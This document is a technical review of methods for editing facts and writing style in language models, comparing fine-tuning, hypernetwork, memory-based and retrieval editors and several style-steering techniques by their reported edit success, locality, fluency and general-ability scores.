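Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to predict every word of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Paris". Gangadhar and Stratos trained it to predict only the answer, here "Paris". For each fact, they then added 15 copies with random text in front, to help the edit generalize to reworded prompts, and 20 unrelated facts that the edits should not change. The table gives the results after they added each change. The edit score is the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and locality.

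| Training | Edit score | Neighbours | N-gram entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.4 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 29.4 |
| Whole sentences | 52.8 | 36.8 | 626.1 | 31.0 |
| Answers only | 54.3 | 34.7 | 563.6 | 6.1 |
| Prefixed copies added | 63.7 | 38.0 | 550.7 | 4.7 |
| Unrelated facts added | 86.5 | 72.0 | 352.0 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia text added | 84.8 | – | 609.2 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 85.8 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 40.1 |

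The unrelated facts nearly doubled the score for neighbouring subjects and brought the edit score level with MEMIT's, but they also made the text extremely repetitive. Its entropy was 3.52 bits, equivalent to about 11 equally common n-grams. A likely reason is that all 360,000 training examples train the model only to give a short answer, not to write sentences. Training on whole sentences didn't lower entropy, which fits this explanation.

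To restore fluency, Gangadhar and Stratos added ordinary text to the training:

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,L_{facts} + \gamma\,L_{Wikipedia}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

$L_{Wikipedia}$ is the usual loss for predicting every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia text. Entropy rose from 352.0 to 609.2, only 2 per cent below the unedited model's, while the edit score fell by 1.7 points.

Fine-tuning with Wikipedia text seems to make the model write normally again, but its longer texts may reflect the new facts no more than the original model's did. The consistency score compares the model's text with reference texts that fit the new fact. MEMIT raised this score from 29.4 to 40.1, whereas fine-tuning with Wikipedia text left it at 29.2.

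Gangadhar and Stratos also tested their method on single edits in GPT-2 XL, but did not report the Wikipedia repair for that test. Entropy was 557.0, compared with 621.9 for ROME. They left preserving the model's general abilities for later work.

### Did the training procedure cause the earlier failures?

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that fine-tuning had done badly because editing researchers applied it in an unusual way. These researchers trained the model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next and never returned, which Yang and colleagues call depth-first training. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, going through the whole set of examples several times.

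They compared depth-first and breadth-first training by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 zsRE facts with FT-M, which trains on the answer only. Both versions updated the weights after every fact. After depth-first training, the model recalled 96 per cent of the last 200 facts but only 51 per cent of the first 200. After breadth-first training, it recalled at least 97 per cent of each group of 200, and success over all the facts rose from 75.3 to 99.7 per cent.

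The order therefore explains most of the forgetting in this experiment, but much less of the damage to general ability. On five tests of academic knowledge, factual recall, sentiment, translation and mathematics, the model averaged 57.3 before editing, 28.3 after depth-first training and 39.3 after breadth-first training. Mistral-7B's average was slightly lower after breadth-first training (15.6) than after depth-first training (18.1). FT-L, the older method with a cap on weight changes, still had zero edit success on Llama with breadth-first training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to FT-L's training on only the last token of each answer.

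To protect general ability, Yang and colleagues also had to average the gradient over several facts before each update and train only one matrix. They chose the matrix by testing 160 locations in the Llama model. Edits at almost all of them succeeded nearly every time, which agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can work where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Training one of the two MLP matrices in a later layer preserved general ability best.

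The resulting method, LocFT-BF, inserted 99.7 per cent of 3,000 CounterFact facts into the Llama model and left its general average at 57.1. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same facts reduced the average to 31.5. In their largest test, Yang and colleagues inserted 100,000 zsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B. Edit success was 99.8 per cent, and success on reworded questions was 57.6 per cent. The general average fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

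These results are impressive, but breadth-first training needs all the facts at hand, so it is closer to batch editing than to sequential editing. Yang and colleagues suggest adding each new fact to the accumulated set and retraining, or collecting new facts into small batches first. At their speed of about 0.27 seconds per fact, each retraining would take more than 13 minutes for 3,000 facts and seven and a half hours for 100,000.

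They also don't report locality, and instead use the general tests as a more direct and rigorous check on unrelated knowledge. *KLOD*, a later paper on a competing method, reports both locality and the general tests after 3,000 CounterFact edits to the same Llama model. The method changes the training loss in three ways. It stops strengthening the new answer once its probability reaches 85 per cent, preserves the relative probabilities of all the other answers, and preserves the model's predictions at earlier points in the prompt. The table shows the effect of each change.

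| Training loss | Edit success | Rewording | Locality | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.9 | 1.2 | 100 | 62.1 |
| Cross-entropy (LocFT-BF) | 99.8 | 55.8 | 1.9 | 41.9 |
| Stops at 85 per cent | 99.7 | 61.7 | 2.0 | 44.2 |
| Stops, preserves earlier predictions | 99.7 | 52.7 | 9.2 | 60.8 |
| Stops, preserves other answers | 99.6 | 52.1 | 41.3 | 60.7 |
| KLOD, all three parts | 99.7 | 47.4 | 44.8 | 60.8 |

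Locality here compares the edited model's answers with the unedited model's, so LocFT-BF's low score means that it changed nearly all of the answers to unrelated prompts. Preserving the predictions at earlier points brought the general average almost back to normal, but locality was still only 9.2 per cent. An average on general tests is therefore a poor substitute for locality, because it can be nearly normal in a model that gives new answers to most neighbouring questions.

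The harm depends on which facts are edited as well as on the method. After 3,000 zsRE edits with LocFT-BF, locality was 51.2 per cent and the model lost no general ability. On CounterFact, Yang and colleagues found almost no general loss, while *KLOD* reports a drop of 20 points. Both papers used the same model, matrix and five tests, and neither explains the difference.

Neither paper reports n-gram entropy or ratings of generated text. The general tests include writing out translations and worked solutions, so a normal average score makes a complete breakdown unlikely. But Yang and colleagues end every training answer with a marker that makes the model stop, so their tests of edit success don't show how it would continue after the answer.

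### Networks that learn to edit

MEND starts from the same gradient as fine-tuning but changes it before applying it to the weights. At a single token, the gradient is the product $\delta k^T$ of a column vector and a row vector. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, takes $\delta$ and $k$ and returns new vectors, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde k$, and MEND adds their product $\tilde\delta \tilde k^T$ to the weight matrix. Working with the two vectors instead of the full matrix keeps the hypernetwork small.

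The hypernetwork learns from many example edits. Its training loss has one term for the new fact, $L_{edit}$, and another, $L_{loc}$, for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the language model's predictions on unrelated prompts before and after the edit. The hypernetwork therefore learns to remove the parts of the gradient that would change predictions about other subjects.

However, the hypernetwork's training examples all come from one fixed model. Each real edit changes that model, so the next fact produces a gradient unlike those the hypernetwork has learned to correct. *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that editors of this kind tend to fail after about 100 edits. In the earlier experiments, models edited with MEND lost their first inserted facts almost immediately. In a large batch, MEND kept n-gram entropy normal only because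 it inserted almost none of the facts.

Li and colleagues' method, RLEdit, trains the hypernetwork on whole sequences of edits. During training, it edits the model, receives the next gradient from the edited model, edits again, and continues to the end of the sequence. The loss at step $t$ is

$$L_t = \sum_{i=t-m}^{t} \mu^{\,t-i}\big(L_{edit,i} + \lambda L_{loc,i}\big) + \eta\,\|\Delta_t\|^2$$

The sum includes the current fact and the $m$ previous ones, and a factor $\mu$ makes older facts count less. The last term penalizes large weight changes. The training procedure adjusts the hypernetwork only after adding up the losses for the whole sequence.

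Li and colleagues describe this as reinforcement learning, with the current weights and the new fact as the state, the weight change as the action, and the negative loss as the reward. The hypernetwork still learns by ordinary backpropagation, so the important difference from MEND is that it is trained on models it has already edited. $L_{loc}$ also compares each edited model with the original, whereas MEMIT's preservation term uses the latest version of the model.

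Li and colleagues report satisfactory results with RLEdit after more than 20,000 edits, at 0.17 seconds each. Yang and colleagues got more mixed results after 3,000 edits, when the model had to write the answers by itself. On zsRE and CounterFact, about two thirds of the edits succeeded in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 44 to 55 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 26 to 36 per cent in Mistral-7B. General ability barely changed in the Llama and Qwen models but fell by about half in Mistral. Beyond 20,000 edits, it dropped sharply in Llama and Qwen too. Training on edited models seems to delay MEND's problem considerably but not remove it. *HiEdit* (2026) builds on the same reinforcement-learning approach.

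### Memories outside the original weights

A memory-based editor leaves the original weights unchanged and decides for each input whether a stored edit applies. If no edit applies, the original model answers as before, so tests of fluency and general ability should show no change. The editor may miss a reworded question about an edited fact, or it may apply an edit to an unrelated question.

Three well-known methods make this decision differently:

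- SERAC (Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of edits. A trained classifier checks whether the input falls under one of them, and if so, a smaller second model answers with that edit in view.
- GRACE (Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2023) stores hidden states from one layer, each with a replacement output and a radius. When a new input's hidden state lies within the radius of a stored one, the layer returns the replacement.
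- WISE (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one MLP matrix and trains only the copy on the new facts. A router uses the layer's activations to choose between the copy and the original.

Choosing GRACE's radius involves a trade-off. If the radius is small, a reworded question about the Space Needle may fall outside it, and the model then answers "Seattle". If the radius is large, a question about another landmark may fall inside it and receive the answer "Paris". *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth et al., 2025) notes that earlier work had found that GRACE generalizes poorly.

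Yang and colleagues measured the percentage of cases in which a model edited with WISE wrote the new answer after 3,000 edits. They did not measure false triggers.

| Model | zsRE: success | zsRE: rewording | CounterFact: success | CounterFact: rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4.2 | 3.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 25.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.7 | 5.2 | 20.2 | 10.2 |

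Between 75 and 96 per cent of the edits failed even on the original prompt, depending on the model and dataset, so rewording can't be the main difficulty. It is still a serious problem in Mistral on CounterFact, where rewording success is less than a fifth of edit success. When edits fail on the original prompt, either the router sends the edited questions to the original matrix, or the copy has lost the facts. The copy could plausibly lose facts because it is itself a weight matrix that receives one edit after another.

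Leaving the original weights unchanged also doesn't guarantee fluent text when an edit applies, because the answer then comes from SERAC's smaller model, GRACE's replacement output or WISE's edited copy. A general test that triggers no edits wouldn't cover any of these.

### Retrieval with half a million facts

Thede and colleagues compared several of these approaches on a much larger set of real changes. They built WikiBigEdit from successive versions of Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. It contains 506,035 questions and answers in eight groups ordered by date. They tested five models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of which could already answer most of the questions.

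The retrieval system stores every new question and answer outside the model. When a user asks something, the system finds the two stored questions closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt with their answers. It does this for every input, so the model has to distinguish relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

Retrieval outperformed all the editing methods. Accuracy was almost perfect on the stored questions, where the system only had to find an identical one. It was 78.6 per cent on reworded questions and 66.2 per cent on versions in the style of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Even with the whole dataset in the store, answering took at most twice as long. But accuracy on reworded questions about older facts declined as the store filled up, since more of the later entries competed with the right one.

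In Llama-2-7b, the editing methods ROME, MEMIT and r-ROME collapsed within the first few hundred updates. r-ROME fixes the inconsistent keys in ROME's original code, so that error can't be the reason. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. Its router may have stopped choosing the edited copy, since a damaged copy that was still answering questions would probably have pushed accuracy below that level.

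Ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA did better than the specialized editors without slowing the model's answers. It worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined until accuracy was no better, and sometimes worse, than before any updates. Thede and colleagues avoided most of this decline by blending the old and new LoRA weights after each group of facts. The blended version learned more slowly at first but overtook plain LoRA after about 100,000 updates, and training on new facts sometimes improved recall of earlier ones.

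Retrieval helped little with questions that combine two new facts. Such a question leaves out the name that connects the facts, so similarity search has trouble finding both. The system retrieved both for only 10 per cent of these questions. When it did, the models were hardly more accurate than when they had only the first fact, so better search alone wouldn't solve the problem.

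## Editing style instead of facts

An edit made with ROME or a similar method takes effect when the name of its subject appears, but a style edit has no such trigger. If someone wants a model to write like Shakespeare, the change should apply at nearly every token, whatever the topic.

A style edit applies to every prompt, so it lacks the main safeguard of fact editing. Fact-editing methods can try to keep the outputs for ordinary keys unchanged, but a style edit has to change them. The usual locality tests also make little sense, since no prompt lies outside the edit. The content of an answer and the quality of the writing should stay the same, but these are harder to check than a single word.

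### Strengthening one direction

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, assume that each style has a style direction, a vector in the model's internal space along which a trait such as pessimism grows or shrinks. To find it, they give a chat model 10,000 harmless instructions twice, once plainly and once with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The poetic prompt, for instance, tells the model to answer in the style of Shakespeare. At each layer, they record the hidden state at the last token and average the differences:

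$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_{style}(x_i) - h_{neutral}(x_i)\big), \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\|r\|}$$

Both runs contain the same instruction, so its topic should largely cancel out. The difference may still include effects that any long system prompt would have, regardless of style.

Every layer supplies one candidate direction, except for the lowest and highest 5 per cent of layers, which Xu and Sheng leave out. They try each candidate on a sample task and let GPT-4 choose the one with the best result. They then use this single direction to change the matrices that write to the running sum, which are the output matrix of the attention part and $W_{proj}$ in each layer:

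$$W' = W \pm \alpha\,\hat r\,\hat r^T W$$

For any input $k$, $\hat r^T W k$ is the component of the matrix's output along the style direction. The edit multiplies this component by $1 + \alpha$ with the plus sign or $1 - \alpha$ with the minus sign, so using the minus sign with $\alpha = 1$ removes it. The rest of the output stays the same.

The change has rank one, like a ROME edit. The row vector in a ROME edit is meant to limit the edit to one subject. Here the row vector is $\hat r^T W$, so the edit changes the matrix's output whenever the original output has a component along the style direction.

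In two dimensions, let $W$ be the identity matrix, let the style direction be $(0, 1)$, and let $\alpha = 1.2$. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key $(1, 1)$ now returns $(1, 2.2)$, which is further in the direction of the style. The key $(1, 0)$ still returns $(1, 0)$. The key $(1, -1)$ now returns $(1, -2.2)$, which is further from the style. A steering vector would have moved all three outputs toward the style by the same amount.

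The edit therefore only amplifies what the layers already write. It can make a neutral model poetic only if the layers' outputs on neutral prompts already lean slightly towards the poetic on balance. This fits a limitation Xu and Sheng report. When they tried to create a botanist who specializes in subtropical orchids, the answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt could bring out.

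### What the edit costs in quality

Xu and Sheng tested eight styles on Llama 3 8B: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. A version of GPT-4o rated the replies to 320 prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 and separately judged whether each had the intended style. The table gives the averages over the eight styles. Preference training means direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones. It used 10,000 samples for each style.

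| Method | Quality | Replies in the style (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.89 | 0 |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99 |
| Preference training | 7.71 | 82 |
| Edit, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 5.23 | 45 |
| Edit, $\alpha$ tuned for each style | 7.13 | 95 |
| Tuned edit, then preference training | 7.95 | 96 |

(The paper prints the shares as fractions, such as 0.95, under a heading that calls them percentages.)

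At the tuned strength, the edit produced the style almost every time and lowered quality by about three quarters of a point. A system prompt did better on both measures in Xu and Sheng's averages, although they write that the edit adheres to the style much better. The edit did better only when they mixed two styles, producing a pessimistic and poetic style in 95 per cent of replies, compared with 75 per cent for a system prompt.

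To mix styles, they add the directions together and use the sum in the same formula. This is not the same as making two separate edits. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two directions, the product in the formula becomes

$$(r_1 + r_2)(r_1 + r_2)^T = r_1r_1^T + r_2r_2^T + r_1r_2^T + r_2r_1^T$$

The last two terms link the styles, so anything poetic in a layer's output also makes the result more pessimistic, and the reverse.

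The edit at $\alpha = 1.0$ lost 2.66 points of quality while producing the style less than half the time, which is hard to explain. Xu and Sheng describe a trade-off in which a weak edit fails to produce the style and a very strong one makes the text incoherent. They searched strengths from 0.5 to 1.9, and the best values lay between 1.1 and 1.4. By their account, the slightly weaker edit at 1.0 should produce less of the style but preserve quality better than edits at those strengths.

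Part of the reason may be that the quality score also depends on adherence to the style, so a plain reply could lose points. But the unedited model never produced the style and still scored 7.89, so this explanation holds only if the judge didn't require the style when rating that model, which the paper doesn't specify. The paper also gives no scores for other edit strengths, which would show whether quality falls as the edit gets stronger.

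The sample replies show damage that an average score can miss. When asked about itself, the model with the rap edit kept repeating the line "I'm the mic's best friend, all the time, all the time". A reply like this could still pass the style test, because the judge was told to reject only replies that clearly lacked the style. The concise sample has 73 words, although the system prompt for that style sets a limit of 50. Xu and Sheng report neither n-gram entropy nor perplexity, so the amount of repetition is unknown.

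The edit did less harm on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scores on six such tests, including MMLU, fell by 0.5 to 1.2 points. But both models lost more than three points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes a model slightly more likely to state unverified things confidently.

They also edited 14 models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, and quality typically fell by less than half a point. Edits that made Llama 3 8B answer in another language lowered quality more, from 7.89 for the unedited model in English to 7.25 for French, 6.85 for Chinese and 6.60 for Japanese. When prompted in English, the edited model also left technical terms such as "Blockchain" in English.

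The clearest practical advantage of an edit over a system prompt is that it takes up no room in the context. In a simulated conversation limited to 8,192 tokens, the oldest text was deleted first, so the system prompt dropped out after about 36 turns and the style disappeared at once. Repeating the prompt at every turn filled the context by turn 23. The edited model kept its style in more than 98 per cent of replies. However, a chat program that always keeps the system prompt would also avoid the sudden loss of style.

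### Switching off style neurons

Some researchers look for individual neurons associated with a style, rather than one direction for the whole model. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, had Llama 3 8B change the style of sentences, for example from informal to formal, while keeping their meaning. The unedited model often changed too little. When asked to make polite sentences impolite, it returned 34 per cent of them unaltered.

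Lai and colleagues found the neurons for each style by running text in that style through the model and selecting the 500 to 10,000 most active MLP neurons. Many neurons appeared in both sets, so they removed these. An earlier selection method had produced neuron sets for text by Democrats and text by Republicans that overlapped by nearly 95 per cent. If the researchers had kept the shared neurons, switching off one style's neurons would have switched off most of the other's too.

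They then set the activations of the chosen neurons to zero while the model ran. Setting each neuron's column in $W_{proj}$ to zero would make the same change permanent, since the neuron affects the output only through that column.

Switching off the neurons of the original style raised the share of rewritten sentences in the new style by only about 0.5 to 5 percentage points, and it made the text less fluent. The table shows GPT-2's perplexity on the rewritten sentences, where higher values mean worse predictions. GPT-2 is a separate model scoring the edited model's output, so this is different from the edited model's own perplexity on human text.

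| Neurons switched off | Informal to formal | Formal to informal | Impolite to polite | Polite to impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 87.7 | 105.4 | 92.3 |
| Original style | 104.2 | 96.8 | 127.3 | 105.1 |
| New style | 113.1 | 106.2 | 136.1 | 112.5 |
| Both styles | 108.2 | 100.8 | 131.2 | 108.6 |
| Original style, with contrastive decoding | 90.8 | 81.5 | 104.9 | 83.4 |

Perplexity rose whether Lai and colleagues switched off the neurons for either style or for both. They attribute this to the model strongly preferring words of the remaining style, which turns the text into a string of such words with little to connect them. This is plausible when one style remains, but it doesn't explain the rise when they switched off both. Some of the damage may therefore come from removing many active neurons of any kind. Switching off the same number of random neurons would have tested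 this, but the paper doesn't report doing so.

Their remedy is contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing the model's final prediction with the prediction from a slightly earlier layer. If $p_{last}$ and $p_{early}$ are a word's probabilities at the two layers, its score is

$$\log\frac{p_{last}}{p_{early}}$$

for words that are probable enough at the last layer. With this change, perplexity fell below that of the unedited model in all 12 directions they tested, which also covered toxicity, politics, authorship and sentiment. It is unclear why. Lai and colleagues say that the method holds back words whose probability suddenly jumps in the last layers because of the missing neurons, but the formula gives such words a higher score, not a lower one.

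Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee a good sentence. One of the paper's successful examples turns a complaint about a dry slice with a weird taste into "The slice was moist and taste good." The new sentence is ungrammatical and contradicts the original description of the slice.

### Neurons that determine the language

Switching off neurons caused much less measurable damage when the aim was to make a model answer in the right language. Llama 3 8B often replies in English to a question in another language, or changes to English partway through its answer. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) looked for the neurons responsible at the token where the unwanted language begins.

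They scored each MLP neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the first wrong-language token. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in the last layers. This agrees with their finding that words in the requested language normally overtake English ones only in those layers, and that in the failed replies the English words stay ahead.

A neuron that helps produce an English word may also be needed for ordinary writing. Nie and colleagues therefore compared the model with a version that had been trained further in many languages. They chose the 100 neurons whose importance had dropped most in that version and set their activations to zero. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7 to 77.8 per cent, averaged over 14 languages. Choosing neurons by importance alone raised it to 67.1 per cent, and choosing those that were most often important had no effect.

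Accuracy fell from 46.4 to 44.9 per cent on XNLI, a multilingual test of inference, and from 98.4 to 98.2 per cent on judging sentiment. The perplexity of the replies under a separate multilingual model improved from 25.8 to 21.8. This is weak evidence of better writing, because many replies had changed from English to another language, and perplexities in different languages aren't directly comparable.

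The retrained model wrote at least 93 per cent of lines correctly in every language. The edited model passed 90 per cent only in Portuguese, Spanish and Italian, and reached 40 per cent in Korean. These results don't support Nie and colleagues' claim that the edit matches multilingual training for most languages.

The smaller loss may come from how they chose the neurons. They switched off 100 neurons that a retrained model had come to rely on less, whereas Lai and colleagues started from hundreds or thousands of neurons that were simply very active. But the two studies tested different tasks, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) warn that one neuron can help represent language, topic and style at the same time, so editing it can affect unrelated text. They prefer to work with learned features, which should separate these roles better.

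### Coherence can collapse while test scores hold

The most detailed evidence on style and fluency comes from steering, not from weight edits. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and a chronically helpless "loser". GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence, defined here as being clear and free of confusion and invented claims.

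Coherence fell as the steering got stronger. It collapsed sooner and more steeply when Izawa and colleagues pushed a neutral model towards an extreme persona than when they pushed a model with that persona back towards neutral. MMLU scores changed by less than 0.5 per cent for every persona except the hallucinating one, even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse.

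MMLU probably doesn't detect the damage because the model only has to choose between given answers, while a long reply gives it many more chances to make mistakes. The steering also affected only the response tokens. If this was also the case on MMLU, the model read each question normally and was steered only while producing a short answer. A weight edit also acts while the model reads the question, so it might lower MMLU scores sooner.

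Perplexity wasn't a reliable guide either. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose about equally in both directions, although coherence was much worse in one. In Llama-3.1-8B, it followed coherence more closely. But Izawa and colleagues calculated it by giving the steered model's text to the unsteered model, so a high score means the original model would have been unlikely to write the text, which may be true of a good joke as well as nonsense. Their result doesn't show how well an edited model's perplexity on human text would detect the same collapse.

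Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar loss of coherence across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Coherence averaged 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 when they asked for the behaviour in the prompt. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering and roughly 80 with prompts. The steering averages cover all the steering trials, so they may include steering strengths that nobody would choose in practice.

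As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked at a moderate strength and then fell, while coherence only fell. Among simple formatting tasks, steering worked for double spacing but often did worse than prompting at writing in capital letters. Steering did best with personality traits, scoring 90.8 against 87.9 for prompting. With public figures such as Marie Curie, it scored 51.4 against 89.1, probably because imitating her takes knowledge as well as tone. Xu and Sheng's failed botanist fits the same pattern.

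### Three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that coherence suffers because a vector taken from the running sum contains much more than the persona. The sum also carries facts, places, dates and everything else that earlier layers have added, so they looked for the part of the model where the persona first appears.

Izawa and colleagues calculated a persona vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP part, then compared the directions. In both models, the vector in the running sum turned sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and hardly changed afterwards. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and add up their outputs. In each of these layers, the same three heads contributed most to all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

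To check that such heads matter, they gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt asking for a persona and zeroed the outputs of the main contributing heads, layer by layer. The persona scores dropped sharply, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect.

They then compared steering at five places in the model by the average persona score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. When they made Qwen2.5-7B humorous, steering the running sum after the MLP part scored 17.8, steering the whole attention output scored 28.9, and steering only the three heads scored 60.7. Steering the heads scored highest in 11 of 12 conditions in Qwen2.5-7B and 9 of 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. The three exceptions in Llama were attempts to make the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination.

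The advantage seems to come from the choice of vector. Let $o_i$ be the output of head $i$, $W_i$ its part of the attention output matrix, and $u_i$ the vector added to it with strength $\beta$. Then

$$\sum_i W_i(o_i + \beta u_i) = \sum_i W_i o_i + \beta\sum_i W_i u_i$$

The last term is the same at every steered token, so steering three heads has the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the running sum after attention. But this vector contains only what those heads contribute to the persona. An editor could store it permanently as a bias, although it would then also act on the prompt's tokens. Izawa and colleagues did not test this.

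The arrangement may be less simple in larger models. Izawa and colleagues again found heads of this kind in Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, but the heads were spread over several layers.

### Turning steering vectors into selective edits

*Steer2Edit* uses a steering vector to decide which parts of the model to change and by how much. It treats every attention head and every MLP neuron as a separate component. For each layer, it calculates one steering vector from the attention output and another from the MLP output, before either enters the running sum. If $W_i$ is a component's output matrix and $\hat v$ the steering vector scaled to length 1, the change is

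$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i\,\hat v\,\hat k_i^T, \qquad \hat k_i = \frac{W_i^T\hat v}{\|W_i^T\hat v\|}$$

For a given vector, the column and row point in the same directions as in Xu and Sheng's edit. But $\lambda_i$ varies across components and can be positive, negative or zero.

To set $\lambda_i$, the method takes the component's average input $\mu_i$ and measures how closely its output for that input agrees with the steering vector:

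$$g_i = \cos(\hat v,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

This number is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for none and −1 for complete opposition. The size of the change is then

$$\lambda_i = \text{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\beta,\; 0)}{\rho(1-\beta)}$$

where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $\beta$, here a number from 0 up to but not including 1, determines how many components stay unchanged. With $\rho = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a component with $g_i = 0.6$ receives a change of 0.5, one with $g_i = -0.4$ receives −0.25, and one with $g_i = 0.1$ receives none.

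The sign of $\lambda_i$ corrects a weakness of the single-direction edit. In the two-dimensional example, amplification pushed the key $(1, -1)$ further away from the style. *Steer2Edit* gives a negative $\lambda_i$ to a component that usually writes against the desired direction, so the component pushes the output away from the trait less strongly. On average, each edit therefore moves the output towards the desired trait, and components unrelated to the trait keep their weights.

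The paper compares the method with three kinds of steering on three tasks, using two models for each task. At the same accuracy on ordinary tests, the method beat the strongest steering method by 17.2 per cent at refusing harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, by 9.8 per cent at preferring true answers, and by 12.2 per cent at shortening the model's written reasoning. The edits for refusal and truthfulness mainly changed a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning changed MLP neurons across many layers.

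Of these tasks, shortening the reasoning is the closest to a change of style, but none of them tests tone or writing style. The ordinary tests cover mathematics, science, programming and common sense, and the main comparisons include no ratings of fluency or coherence. Izawa and colleagues found that models steered toward personas kept nearly normal MMLU scores even after their text had become incoherent, so good accuracy alone can't show that a model edited in this way still writes well.
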